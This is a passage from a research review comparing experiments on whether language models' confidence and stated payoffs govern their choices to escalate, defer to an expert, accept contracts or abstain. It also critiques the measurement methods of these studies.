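A threshold above 100% comes from extending the line beyond any possible accuracy. Suppose a model escalates 90% of cases when the accuracy is 60%, and 75% of cases when it is 90%. The line falls by half a point for each point of accuracy, so it reaches the 50% that defines the threshold only at an accuracy of 140%. Even if its predictions were certain to be right, this model would escalate about 70% of the time. That can't be justified however much worse an error is than an escalation, because escalating a case that is certain to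 be right only wastes someone's time.

The basic prompt didn't say how bad an error would be, so the other thresholds show what each model does without that information and aren't mistakes in themselves. The models differ widely. The figures are rough, because a straight line fits some of the models poorly, and several escalated more at some higher accuracies than at lower ones.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also removed the hints to infer the models' estimates of their own accuracy. If a model escalates 30% of cases both without a hint and with a hint that implies 85% accuracy, they take 85% as its estimate of its own accuracy. This assumes that removing the hint changes the model's confidence but not its threshold for escalating. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its true accuracy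 of 78%, but only because large errors cancelled out. Its estimates were as much as 38 points too low on loans and as much as 27 points too high on toxic comments.

A model's self-estimate did not reliably predict its threshold for acting. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate, at 97%, but was among the most reluctant to act. Errors in the self-estimate and the threshold can therefore offset each other within one model, so fixing only one could make its decisions worse.

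Some models did take the penalties for wrong actions and escalations into account when the prompt stated them. The researchers told Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5-mini that a wrong action was four times as bad as an escalation, which means a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. They then counted how often each model made the better choice, given the accuracy in the hint. Stating the penalties hardly helped Qwen, which went from 62.0% to 63.9%, and longer reasoning alone didn't help. With both, it reached 78.8%. GPT-5-mini rose from 64.7% to 75.8% with the penalties alone and to 87.1% with longer reasoning too. Because the hint supplied the accuracy, these scores mainly measure whether a model can use a probability and the penalties to make a decision. Both models did this fairly well when they could reason at length.

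### Asking for help at a guaranteed loss

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models from three developers, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on 2,291 four-option questions about academic subjects. The models could reply with a digit from 1 to 4 to answer, or with 5 to delegate to an expert. The prompt stated the expert's accuracy (60%, 80% or 95%), a fixed point deduction for asking (0, 0.1 or 0.2) and a point deduction for waiting (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.45, 0.8 or 1.5). Each model was tested on every question under all 54 combinations of these values.

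A right answer earned one point and a wrong answer earned nothing, whether the model or the expert gave it. Asking the expert lowered the model's score by the charges, even if the expert was wrong. The model should therefore ask when its own chance of being right is below the expert's accuracy minus the charges. If the expert is right 80% of the time and the charges total 0.3 points, the model should ask only if its own chance is below 50%.

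At the highest waiting charge, 1.5 points, answering alone scores at least half a point more than asking the expert, whatever the model's chance of being right. Asking scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 if the expert is right and −1.5 if the expert is wrong, and any fixed fee lowers both scores. Answering alone scores at least 0, even if the answer is wrong.

All seven models asked an expert even when asking could not raise their expected score. Averaged over the nine combinations of accuracy and fee, the rate of asking ranged from 20.8% to 94.1% across models. Overconfidence can't explain this, because an overconfident model would ask too rarely. The rates were similar (20.3% to 96.2%) with a waiting charge of 0.8, where asking was also always the worse choice. Asking the best expert would earn an average of 0.15 points (0.95 − 0.8), while answering would earn at least 0.25, because the option a model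 thinks most likely out of four always has a probability of at least 25%.

The models often responded to the charges in the wrong direction. To predict how often each model should ask the expert, the researchers measured its confidence in a separate run with no expert and adjusted that confidence to match the model's accuracy. By that standard, introducing a waiting charge of 0.1 points should have reduced asking by 10 to 16 percentage points, but in four of the models it rose by 12 to 14 percentage points.

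Making the expert more accurate had hardly more effect. When asking was free, raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased asking by 42 to 72 points, but the actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6.

Yet every model asked more often when it was less confident, and this held after the researchers allowed for the 54 combinations. With no waiting charge, the models asked on 38% to 98% of the questions in their least confident tenth and on 0% to 52% of those in their most confident tenth. So their choices reflected something about the question, or about their chances with it, but took very little account of what they would gain or lose by asking.

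### Whether the models misread the prices

One possible reason is that any mention of the expert makes asking more likely. In a version with no charges, You and colleagues added that the expert would reply after 0 seconds. This gave the models no useful information, but five of the seven asked more often, by between 0.7 and 23 points. Lengthening the wait to 10 seconds reduced asking in three models, by at most 8.1 points. When they moved the charge from asking to answering, which should make asking more attractive, six models adjusted less than they should have.

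The models also responded differently to offers of equal value. An expert who is right 90% of the time and charges 0.1 points is worth the same as a free expert who is right 80% of the time, because both yield 0.8 points on average. In a test on school science questions, raising the expert's accuracy and charge by equal amounts made Qwen3-4B ask 7.6 percentage points more often. Replacing a charge for waiting with an equal fixed fee also changed how often some models asked.

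To check whether the models could handle the numbers, the researchers tested them on the arithmetic without the questions. All seven could pick the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time, and all could nearly always find the charge for deferring in the prompt. They did much worse when they had to combine the figures. For example, if the prompt puts the model's accuracy at 70%, the expert's at 90% and the charge at 0.3, the model should answer, because deferring has an expected score of 0.9 minus 0.3, or 0.6, which is less than 0.7. On problems like this, the models chose the better action only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time, where always choosing the same action would score 50%. When the prompt gave both expected scores and the models only had to compare them, they chose correctly 83.4% to 99.7% of the time.

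Much of the trouble therefore seems to come from working out what each option is worth. These models had to choose with a single token and with reasoning switched off, so they couldn't write out a subtraction. This explanation fits the escalation results, where stating the cost helped Qwen3.5-9B only when it could reason. It also fits the experiment in which Kumaran and colleagues told models which threshold to use, so the models didn't have to derive it from payoffs. Those models deferred more as the threshold rose.

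Arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, though, because introducing the first charge still increased asking in all seven models, by 0.7 to 12 points, when the prompt for the academic questions stated the expected score from asking. A fuller table of scores, tested with three models on the science questions, made the models' own answers less accurate, by 5.6 to 35.6 points under the original wording. Unrelated text of the same length did much less harm. Showing a model the payoffs while it answers can lower its score more than better choices about asking raise it.

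The response format probably accounts for part of the result. In the main experiment, the digit 5 always meant asking, so a model with a habit of writing 5 would seem to be choosing to ask for help. In the science test, the researchers rotated the labels. At the highest waiting charge and with an 80% expert, Qwen3-4B still asked on 58.3% of questions, but Gemma-4-E4B asked on only 12.3% and SmolLM3-3B on 6.9%. Gemma had asked on 56.0% at that charge in the main experiment. The two tests also used different questions, so the labels may not explain all of Gemma's drop.

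The fault isn't limited to single-digit responses. In another version, models answered trivia questions in words or called a tool that fetched a stored answer from Qwen3-32B. Five of the eight models still called the tool on more than 5% of questions when calling it lost them at least half a point, and Gemma-4-E4B called it on 90.3%.

The researchers chose the seven main models partly because they asked for help between 5% and 95% of the time when it was free. This excluded models that almost never ask, which are the least likely to waste points on an expert. In a wider comparison of 46 models from nine developers, with an expert who was right 80% of the time and no fixed fee, the fault was common but far from universal. At the highest waiting charge, 28 models asked on clearly more than 5% of questions, including 16 that asked on clearly more than half. For the other 18, the data don't establish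 a rate above 5%.

The 46 included two recent OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, but the totals alone don't show that models this new share the fault. You and colleagues also tested these two with a 95% expert, but they used a different and larger set of questions, so any change in the models' asking could come from the questions instead of the expert.

### Work contracts

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) reached almost the opposite conclusion. They offered models a series of nine contracts, each to write a short Python program. A model that accepted a contract earned a dollar if its program passed every test and lost a dollar if it failed. Declining cost nothing, so a model should accept only when its chance of success was above 50%. The model could see earlier contracts and their results, so it had a chance to learn from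 its failures.

The researchers ran 512 such series with hidden reasoning switched off. Half of the contracts were within each model's ability, so accepting or declining all of them would earn nothing on average. The models overestimated their chances throughout, even after failing at about half of the contracts in view. But some, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first.

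They did so mostly by accepting fewer contracts, and got only a little better at telling feasible contracts from infeasible ones. Suppose 50 of 100 contracts are feasible. A model that accepts all 100 breaks even. If it accepts only 50 and is moderately good at picking feasible ones, so that 33 of the 50 are feasible, it earns $33 and loses $17. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the ideal acceptance rate of about 50% by the fifth contract. GPT-4.1 barely changed its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero.

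Barkan and colleagues then checked whether each model's decisions were consistent with its stated chances of success. They grouped the decisions by how much money the model had at the time and, for each group, found the cut-off that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. The models almost always kept to these cut-offs. The researchers concluded that the decisions were approximately rational and that the inflated estimates caused the poor results.

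A model could count as "rational" here even if it accepted only contracts above 80%, because the cut-offs came from the models' choices and not from the payoffs. The researchers treat a high cut-off as dislike of risk. A model with an 80% cut-off should be indifferent between accepting and declining at exactly 80%. If winning a dollar is worth 1 to it, losing a dollar must then be worth −4, because 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. By this method, every model disliked risk.

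The same cut-offs could also reflect a correction for overconfidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stated chances of success fell only a little over the nine contracts, while its acceptance rate fell a lot. If a model has learned from its failures that it tends to state 80% when the truth is nearer 50%, accepting only above 80% is correct even if the model isn't risk-averse. The prompt also encouraged caution by instructing models to decline any contract they weren't confident about and to take note of past failures.

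The format also helped to make estimates and decisions agree, because the model wrote its chance of success and its decision in the same reply. It would be odd for a model to write "yes" just after writing "30%", whatever had produced the number. Agreement within one reply is therefore weaker evidence that confidence drives decisions than agreement between separate runs. Also, a model that accepts nearly everything will fit a very low cut-off almost perfectly, even if its estimates have no effect on its decisions.

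The contracts also required little self-knowledge. The researchers drew most of them from 271 tasks that every model had completed and 193 that every model had failed, so a model could have chosen well by estimating how hard a task is for language models in general. The models' poor choices therefore suggest that their estimates of difficulty were poor.

### Estimates that get worse along the way

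A model working on a long task could defer at many points, and its estimates of success might improve as it learns more about the problem. Barkan and colleagues tested this on 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, in which a model edits a software project's code to fix a reported fault. The model could take up to 70 actions, such as running a command, and after each one it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. It had no option to defer, so this experiment tests only the estimates.

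Of the ten models, only GPT-4o became much less overconfident as it worked, while all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to complete, which at first made their estimates better at separating successes from failures. But it also rose, more slowly, on tasks they went on to fail, and by the later steps their estimates separated the two less well than at the start. Several of these models regained this ability when the researchers asked for a final estimate after the work.

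Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others. If a system uses its latest estimate to decide whether to continue, it could become less likely to hand over a failing task the longer it works on it.

### Giving models their own scores

If bad estimates were the main problem, giving models better ones should help. In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) tried this with 16 models. Wang first measured each model's accuracy in eight domains, including arithmetic, spatial reasoning and social reasoning, and classed a domain as weak if the model's accuracy there was below its own median. The models then worked on tasks that combined two domains. For each domain's part of a task, a model could go ahead alone, use a tool or pass the part on for review.

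The main measure is the failure rate, the share of weak-domain parts that the model answered wrongly instead of deferring. With no extra information, it averaged 60.0%. Including the model's own scores by domain in the prompt made no real difference (60.5%). Adding an instruction to act on the scores lowered the rate to 51.4%. When an outside program used the scores to enforce deferral, it fell to 14.3%. Wang concludes that models fail at control, not monitoring.

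A fall from 60.0% to 14.3% is a reduction of 76%, as the abstract states, but other parts of the paper give different figures. A table comparing MIRROR with earlier work gives 62%, and an appendix gives about 60% for each of the two set-ups that had tools. Another appendix gives 53% under what it calls the main definition of a weak domain. The chart of the four conditions also gives the number of models as both 10 and 16. One possible reason for the different reductions is that a third set-up, without tools, had no enforced condition. If its results were included in the average for the first condition, they would distort the comparison with the enforced condition. The enforced condition reduced failures in every version, but the size of the reduction is unreliable.

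A large drop was also nearly inevitable, because the measure counts only wrong answers that a model gives by itself. A program that defers every weak-domain part would bring the measure to zero, regardless of how many of those parts the model could have done. According to Wang, the model would not have failed 38.7% of the parts deferred in the enforced condition. Whether deferring is worthwhile depends on how often whoever takes over is right. The share of parts that end up correct rises from 37% to 47% if they are right half the time, and to 62% if they are right 80% of the time.

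The evidence that the models already knew their weak points is thin. The paper treats the "MIRROR gap" as a sign of partial self-knowledge, but this gap is the difference between a model's accuracy when it bets on its answers and its accuracy when it answers freely. It doesn't compare confidence with accuracy. A related index subtracts from this gap the share of weak-domain parts on which the model avoided a confident failure, and Wang interprets a negative result as a sign that the model knows better than it acts. But for a given gap, the index falls as the model avoids more of these failures, so a model that fails less looks worse at acting on what it knows. For example, a model with a gap of 0.15 scores −0.45 if it fails confidently on 40% of those parts and +0.05 if it does so on 90%.

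The remaining finding is that telling models their scores didn't change what they did. This points to a failure of control, though perhaps a mild one, because the models in that condition weren't told how to use the scores. Without a stated penalty for errors or for deferring, it isn't clear that a model with 40% accuracy in a domain should refuse to try.

### Why the experiments disagree

Barkan et al. argue that models act sensibly on bad estimates, while You et al. and Wang argue that models fail to act on the information they have. Their experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

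Most importantly, the contracts always paid one dollar and risked one dollar. A model that went ahead whenever its confidence was above 70%, regardless of the payoffs, would keep perfectly to a cut-off in the contract experiment and count as rational. In the expert experiment, the same model would ask equally often whether asking was free or ruinous. Real models may resemble this one. Even in the expert experiment, they asked more often when they were less confident, but their threshold hardly changed with the payoffs.

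The experiments also measured confidence differently. The contract experiment used the confidence that models stated, while You and colleagues used token probabilities in their main experiment. In the abstention experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, the correlation between these two measures was only about 0.3 to 0.4, so a decision can fit one and conflict with the other. The choice of measure matters less for the guaranteed loss, which is a mistake at any level of confidence.

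A fairer comparison would keep the stated confidence and change the payoffs. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) roughly does this by varying the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points, while a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns zero. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 9% at the lowest penalty, 91% at a penalty of 10 and 99% at a penalty of 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely hard expert questions, ten models answered almost everything at every penalty. Their stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either, and telling them to use it to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

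This supports the explanation that thresholds don't move, even when the models state their confidence. It also shows how large the other fault, overconfidence, can be. At penalties of 10 or more, GPT-4.1-mini stated an average confidence of 91%, but its calibration error implies that it was right only about 7% of the time. Its stated confidence fell short of the level the rule required for answering by an average of only about six points. Answering would have been a small mistake if that confidence had been accurate, but overconfidence made it a severe one.

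The models that could reason at length also answered too often in this test, so having room to work out a threshold isn't enough by itself. GPT-5-mini did much better on the escalation task, where the prompt gave it an accuracy figure and a simple cost ratio. On the exam questions, it had to estimate its own chance of being right as well as derive the threshold.

Researchers could test whether the model's estimates or its control is at fault by offering it the coding contracts with penalties of $1, $4 and $9, for which the right thresholds are 50%, 80% and 90%. The model would give its estimate and its decision in separate runs, so that neither could influence the other. If it accepted fewer contracts as the penalty rose, but still too many, its estimates would be the likely cause. If it accepted the same contracts at every penalty, the problem would be control, meaning how it uses its estimates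 to decide.

### Letting an outside rule decide

If a model has useful confidence but uses it badly, a simple program could decide for it whether to defer. You et al. tried this in their trivia experiment, where the expert was right 64% of the time. They collected each model's stated confidence separately, adjusted it to match the model's accuracy, and had a program use it to choose between the model's stored answer and the expert's. Across 18 combinations of costs and wordings, the program earned between 0.18 and 0.27 points more per question than the models' own choices did. The answers were the same in both cases, so the whole gain came from choosing between them better.

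But the program did just as well without the confidence scores. When the researchers gave it only each model's average accuracy, so that it made the same choice on every question in a given condition, the gain was 0.19 to 0.28 points. The gain came from taking the penalties into account.

The choice of penalties partly explains this. When the penalty for waiting is 0.8 or 1.5 points, the expected score from asking is below zero, so the model should never ask. In another version, the penalty was for the battery power used by answering, and once it reached 0.45, the model should always ask. In seven of the 18 conditions, the right choice is therefore the same at any level of confidence. Confidence on individual questions can help only when the threshold for answering falls near the middle of a model's confidence range, and a test with more such conditions might have shown that it does.

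The same caution applies to the exam questions with rising penalties. Wang and colleagues applied the best rule for when to answer to each model's stated confidence and recovered much of the loss. On a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty, GPT-4.1-mini's average score rose from −0.85 to −0.17. Yet all ten models still scored below the zero they would have got by never answering. The rule helped because it made the models abstain far more often, and their overconfidence caused the remaining losses.

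Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, used an outside controller for a related decision, whether to try a problem again. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first rated its chance of solving a problem, from 0 to 1, without working on it. It then attempted the problem and rated its answer. A small classifier, fitted to the ratings and results on 100 other problems, used both ratings to decide whether to accept the answer or start again. The model could make up to four attempts. If it made more than one, a separate run of the model picked the best.

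Across 1,859 problems in science, programming and visual reasoning, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.9% with the controller, which used an average of 2.4 attempts per problem. Always making four attempts and letting a model choose among them reached 53.7% and cost almost twice as much. Accuracy improved on problems where the model had rated its first answer low or middling, but fell from 67% to 64% where it had rated that answer highly.

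It is less clear how much of this came from the ratings. In a check on 100 problems, the full system scored 47.0%, and a version that retried at random, with the same average number of attempts, scored 45.7%. With so few problems, a difference that small is little evidence that the ratings improved accuracy. The ratings did carry information, since the first answer was right 76.7% of the time when the controller stopped after one attempt, compared with 42.6% when the stopping was random. But recognizing a good first answer mainly saves effort, and to gain accuracy the system also has to find a better answer when it tries again.

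Cao and colleagues also argue that models don't use their self-assessments on their own, because the nine models they examined didn't consistently reason for longer when their ratings were low. But a low rating doesn't obviously call for longer reasoning, since extra effort is most useful on problems that a model has a fair chance of solving and is wasted on hopeless ones. A controller built to defer could retry the first kind and hand over the second.

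Such a controller would also need a model with useful ratings. Of the nine models, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed all the researchers' checks on discrimination and calibration. Google's Gemini 3 Flash ranked problems well before solving them, with an AUROC of 0.818. Its ratings were far from its true accuracy, but a fitted rule can correct that mismatch. Gemma 4's advance ratings had an AUROC of 0.534, too close to chance for any rule to make much use of them.

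## How the decision changes with context

A model that defers sensibly in one experiment may defer far too often, or hardly ever, in another. Three things can cause this. The prompt may change what the model knows or how confident it is. It may also change the confidence threshold below which the model defers, without changing its confidence. Or the model may be able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones in one task but not in another.

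On Kadavath and colleagues' rodeo question, the model became far more confident after seeing a relevant article, and it would be sensible for a model to stop deferring at that point. An experimenter can detect such a change in confidence by repeating the baseline test under each prompt and checking whether accuracy or token probabilities change.

Detecting a change in a model's threshold requires comparing questions on which it is equally confident. Suppose a model defers on 30% of questions under one wording and 50% under another. Among the questions on which its confidence is about 60% under both wordings, if it defers on 20% with the first and 55% with the second, its threshold has moved. If it defers on 20% with both, the extra deferrals must come from questions on which its confidence changed. The best threshold depends on the payoffs, so the two conditions should also have equal expected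 scores. The expert experiment by You and colleagues included two offers with equal expected scores, and Qwen3-4B still asked more often when the expert was both more accurate and more expensive.

The wording of an instruction alone can have a large effect on how often a model defers. When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma to defer if its confidence was below 100%, only 13 of 20 paraphrases of the instruction made it defer more than 80% of the time. The wording seems to have changed Gemma's threshold, but some paraphrases may also have changed its confidence, which the researchers measured once, in a separate run.

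In the Delegate Game, few models showed self-knowledge on all four question sets, which may mean that the ability appears only in some tasks. To establish that, researchers would need to give the tasks the same response format and payoffs, and show that results differ more between two tasks than between two halves of the same task.

### Prompts that change several things at once

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models 1,000 logic problems. In each one, a conclusion was either true or false given some statements. When the prompt also offered "Unknown", the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points. They chose a random word such as "Triangular" almost as often. On ordinary four-option questions, the models picked the extra option at most 7.4% of the time.

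When the researchers removed the option to abstain, the models correctly answered about 66% of the problems they had abstained on. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could have solved the problems they declined. That is true of some of them, but guessing scores 50% here, so a model that knew about a third of the answers and guessed the rest would also get about 66%. Average accuracy on all the problems was about 79%, so the models were abstaining more often on the ones they found hard.

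The extra option also changes the question, because in the collections that supplied these problems, "Unknown" is the right answer when the statements don't give enough information to decide. A model that picks it may be making a mistake in logic rather than abstaining. That would fit the models' later explanations for these choices, 95% to 100% of which were that the problem was unanswerable.

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports that a confident earlier statement by the assistant cut Gemma's abstention by 31.9 points when the evidence was neutral, while an insistent user raised abstention in OpenAI's gpt-oss by 41.3 points. The assistant's statement could have raised Gemma's confidence or lowered its threshold for answering. The insistent user asked the model to confirm a claim, and a reply that it couldn't was counted as abstention. The speaker and the wording also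 changed together, so their effects can't be separated.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) uses a more tightly controlled design. The question and answer stay the same, but the prompt attributes the answer to either the model or the user before asking for a confidence rating. The two versions still differ in wording ("your answer" or "the answer") and in which turn of the conversation contains the answer.

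### One battery, six domains

Cacioli's Metacognitive Monitoring Battery, released in April 2026, tests for differences between tasks. Twenty models answered 524 items in six domains: learning, metacognition, social cognition, attention, executive function and prospective regulation. In one learning item, the model is given made-up words for shapes and must choose which new object should have the same name. In an executive-function item, it must decide whether 0.000999 or 0.00100 is larger. In the first five domains, the model judged each answer after giving it, using the keep-or-withdraw and betting questions described earlier.

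The main measure is the withdrawal difference, which is the percentage of wrong answers that a model withdraws minus the percentage of right answers that it withdraws. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 items right. If it withdraws 8 of its 20 wrong answers and 4 of its 80 right ones, the difference is 40% minus 5%, or 35 percentage points. A model that withdraws all of its answers or none of them scores zero.

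The withdrawal difference depends on the model's threshold as well as its discrimination. Suppose confidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong, with centres one standard deviation apart. A model that withdraws 5% of its right answers will then withdraw 26% of its wrong ones, a difference of 21 points. If its threshold rises and it withdraws 31% of its right answers, it will withdraw 69% of its wrong ones, and the difference rises to 38 points. The AUROC is 0.76 in both cases.

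Cacioli sorted 20 models into profiles. Five had "blanket confidence", meaning they kept at least 95% of their answers. One, DeepSeek R1, withdrew nearly everything. Eight withdrew selectively, with an average difference of at least 15 points. These labels are sensitive to the cut-offs, since moving them by five points reclassifies nine or ten of the models. A model can also keep most of its answers and still monitor itself well. If it is right 96% of the time and withdraws every error, it keeps 96% of its answers.

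In November, *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) corrected several errors in the analysis of these data. In the corrected figures, Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the five models with blanket confidence, withdrew only three of 452 answers. All three were wrong, but it kept 27 other wrong answers. The model apparently had some information about its mistakes but used a very low threshold for keeping an answer.

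Cacioli reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6's withdrawal difference ranged from 8.3 points in learning to 93.0 in executive function. But Sonnet got 86 of the 88 executive-function items right, so the 93.0 figure depends on only two errors. That figure is consistent with Sonnet withdrawing both errors and 6 of its 86 right answers. If Sonnet had kept one of the errors, the difference would have been 43 points.

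The learning result is consistent with Sonnet withdrawing 2 of 13 errors. If Sonnet had been equally likely to withdraw each of its 15 errors in the two domains, there would still be about a 6% chance that its four withdrawals included both executive-function errors. These are also the two most extreme of its five domains, which makes the large gap weaker evidence than it looks. Pooling all five domains gives Sonnet a difference of 24.8 points, while Cacioli gets 39.4 by averaging the domains equally.

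Scores were only moderately consistent across the six domains (Cronbach's alpha was 0.54, where 1 is perfect consistency). Cacioli expected this if self-monitoring differs by domain, as it partly does in people. Noise would also lower consistency, and because the battery presented each item to each model only once, its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

Cacioli (2026) collected answers and stated confidence from 33 models for *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, using up to 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones best in applied subjects such as law and medicine (average AUROC 0.750) and worst in formal reasoning (0.655) and natural science (0.662).

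Cacioli split each model's questions at random into two halves. The models' overall AUROCs in the two halves had a correlation of 0.87, but a single model's pattern across the six subject groups typically had a correlation of only 0.16 between halves. So some models' stated confidence is reliably more informative than others', and subjects differ somewhat on average, but these data can't establish that a particular model's confidence is more informative in law than in physics.

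### Why DeepSeek R1 withdrew right answers

In the battery's first five domains, R1 made only six errors, yet it withdrew 428 of its 452 answers. Cacioli's corrected counts are:

| | Bet that the answer was correct | Did not bet |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the answer | 6 | 18 |
| Withdrew the answer | 171 | 257 |

R1 withdrew 95% of its right answers, and on 37% of them it also bet that the answer it was withdrawing was correct. It bet on 40% of the answers it withdrew but only 25% of those it kept. If a single level of confidence had driven both choices, it should have bet more often on the answers it kept.

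Cacioli suggested that R1's long reasoning raised so many doubts that it withdrew answers on principle. That can't be a general effect of reasoning, because Qwen's 80B reasoning model kept 26 of its 27 errors. The battery's sample prompts also attach no score to keeping, withdrawing or betting, so R1 had no stated reason to keep a good answer. R1's confidence was still informative in the atlas, where its 0-to-100 ratings of its answers had an AUROC of 0.769.

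R1's judgement originally seemed inverted, as if it kept mainly its wrong answers, partly because of a software fault. In the prospective task, R1 declined 71 of 72 questions, but the software recorded these as answers that R1 had kept and bet on, then marked them wrong. Cacioli has withdrawn the description of R1's judgement as inverted. The published data for the other five domains don't include R1's replies, so outside researchers can't check them for similar faults.

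### Judging before and after answering

The rate of answering directly in the prospective task had a correlation of only 0.17 with the average withdrawal difference, with a wide interval. The correlation between the models' ranks was −0.14, so even the direction is uncertain. With 20 models, the study had only a 25% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3.

Measurement error in either measure would also lower the correlation between them (*From Prompts to Constructs*, 2025). The expected correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If both measures had a reliability of 0.68, the estimate for the battery as a whole, an observed correlation of 0.17 would imply a true correlation of 0.25. That is still weak, so the small number of models is probably the bigger problem.

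Cacioli therefore puts more weight on individual models. GPT-5.4 withdrew errors selectively but, like Sonnet, answered 98.6% of the prospective questions directly. Claude Haiku 4.5 also withdrew selectively, but took a hint 13.9% of the time. Gemma 3 27B answered only 36.1% directly, although its withdrawal difference was just 10.9 points.

These comparisons set a measure of selectivity against a measure of frequency. A model that gets 95% of questions right and asks for help only on those it would miss will answer about 95% directly, as will a model that asks for help on a random 5%. A fair counterpart to the withdrawal difference would compare how often a model seeks help on questions it would miss and on questions it would get right. That requires a baseline test, which the prospective task didn't have. The task also used different questions from the other five tasks, so the timing of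 the judgement isn't the only difference.

Cacioli added this task as an exploratory extension and did not preregister it, unlike the other five. Its payoffs made answering directly sensible for an accurate model, and faulty grading hid how accurate the models were. Cacioli later found that 83 of the 168 answers marked wrong were correct but written in another notation, such as H₂O with a subscript. The grader also accepted 2.7141 for the constant e, which is about 2.7183. Cacioli has withdrawn an earlier finding that judgements before and after answering disagreed in 12 of the 20 models. The correlation of 0.17 doesn't use these grades, so it still stands, though it may be of limited value.

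### How the question about confidence alters the answer

All 20 models in the battery were also in the atlas, but Cacioli found no correlation (0.00) between how well they judged their own answers in one and in the other. In the battery, Gemma 3 12B withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones, but its stated confidence on MMLU barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.505, where 0.5 is chance). The two tests used different questions and different response formats, so either could explain the difference. Noise in the MMLU results is a less likely cause, because the AUROCs correlated at 0.88 with those from a second sample of MMLU questions.

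The choice of rating scale also matters. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence on questions about academic subjects, school mathematics and common misconceptions. On a scale from 0 to 100, the three numbers each model used most made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 100 on 68% of questions but answered only 79% of those correctly.

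Dai and Wang then changed the confidence scale. They measured the ratio of how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones to how well the model performs the task. A scale from 0 to 20 improved this ratio for all six models, for example from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. A scale from 60 to 100 lowered it for all six, for example from 0.92 to 0.69 for GPT-5.2. On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, Qwen3-30B gave ratings well outside the permitted range 21% of the time.

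Some of these effects may come from the analysis. Dai and Wang converted every rating to a fraction of its scale and counted it as high confidence above a fixed cut-off, such as 0.9. A rating of 95 becomes 0.95 on the standard scale but 0.875 on the scale from 60 to 100, so it counts as high confidence only on the standard scale. Comparing AUROCs, which need no cut-off, would show more clearly whether the ratings had become less informative.

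Studies disagree about how stable stated confidence is when the request changes. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.126 between ratings given in two formats. *Look It Up* (2025) found correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, but it used only 100 questions and two nearly identical requests for a number between 0 and 1. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports average robustness scores of 0.986 when the request for an answer changed and 0.913 when the request for confidence changed. Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer were less stable. Stated confidence is probably more stable when a strong model gets a lightly reworded request than when a weak model gets a new format.

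But a high correlation doesn't guarantee the same decisions. If a new wording lowers every rating by ten points, the correlation is perfect, but a system that defers below 90 will now also defer on everything it used to rate from 90 to 99. The choice of cut-off matters a lot because most ratings are near the top of the scale. In the atlas, the typical model rated 91% of questions at 90 or above. Cacioli found that 24 of the 33 models rated nearly all their errors at 50 or above, so a cut-off of 50 would catch almost none of those errors.

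### Repeating the same test

To attribute a change in a model's choices to context, researchers need to know how much those choices vary when the context stays the same. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes test-retest reliability (consistency when the same prompt is repeated) from parallel-forms reliability (consistency across prompts with the same meaning). Researchers still need to check test-retest reliability when the temperature is set to zero, which makes the model always pick its most probable token, because small numerical differences between runs can change a reply and a company may update a model without notice.

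Few of these experiments include a repeat. In one that does, Cacioli tested GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, twice on the same 598 MMLU questions, three months apart. The model was either right both times or wrong both times on 98.5% of the questions, but its confidence ratings in the two runs had a correlation of only 0.71. Its AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.759, but with only 35 errors in one run and 38 in the other, the rise could be due to chance.

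Nobody has repeated the battery's keep-or-withdraw test in this way. Cacioli instead drew 1,000 random halves of each model's items and, for each half, classified the model's withdrawals as usable, unusable or uncertain. Only six of the 20 models received the same classification as in the full test at least 90% of the time.

### What to hold fixed

A sound test of how context affects the decision would change one feature of the prompt at a time and keep the model version, questions, answer options, deferral label and expected scores the same. It would also measure confidence separately for each version of the prompt.

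A study of how wording affects the decision would also run each version of the prompt at least twice. Suppose a model makes the same choice to answer or defer on 70% of questions when the wording changes. If it makes the same choice on 90% when the prompt is identical, the new wording has had an effect beyond the usual variation. If that figure is only 72%, the usual variation accounts for almost all of the changes. Where the wording does have an effect, comparing questions on which the model is equally confident will show whether its threshold for answering moved.

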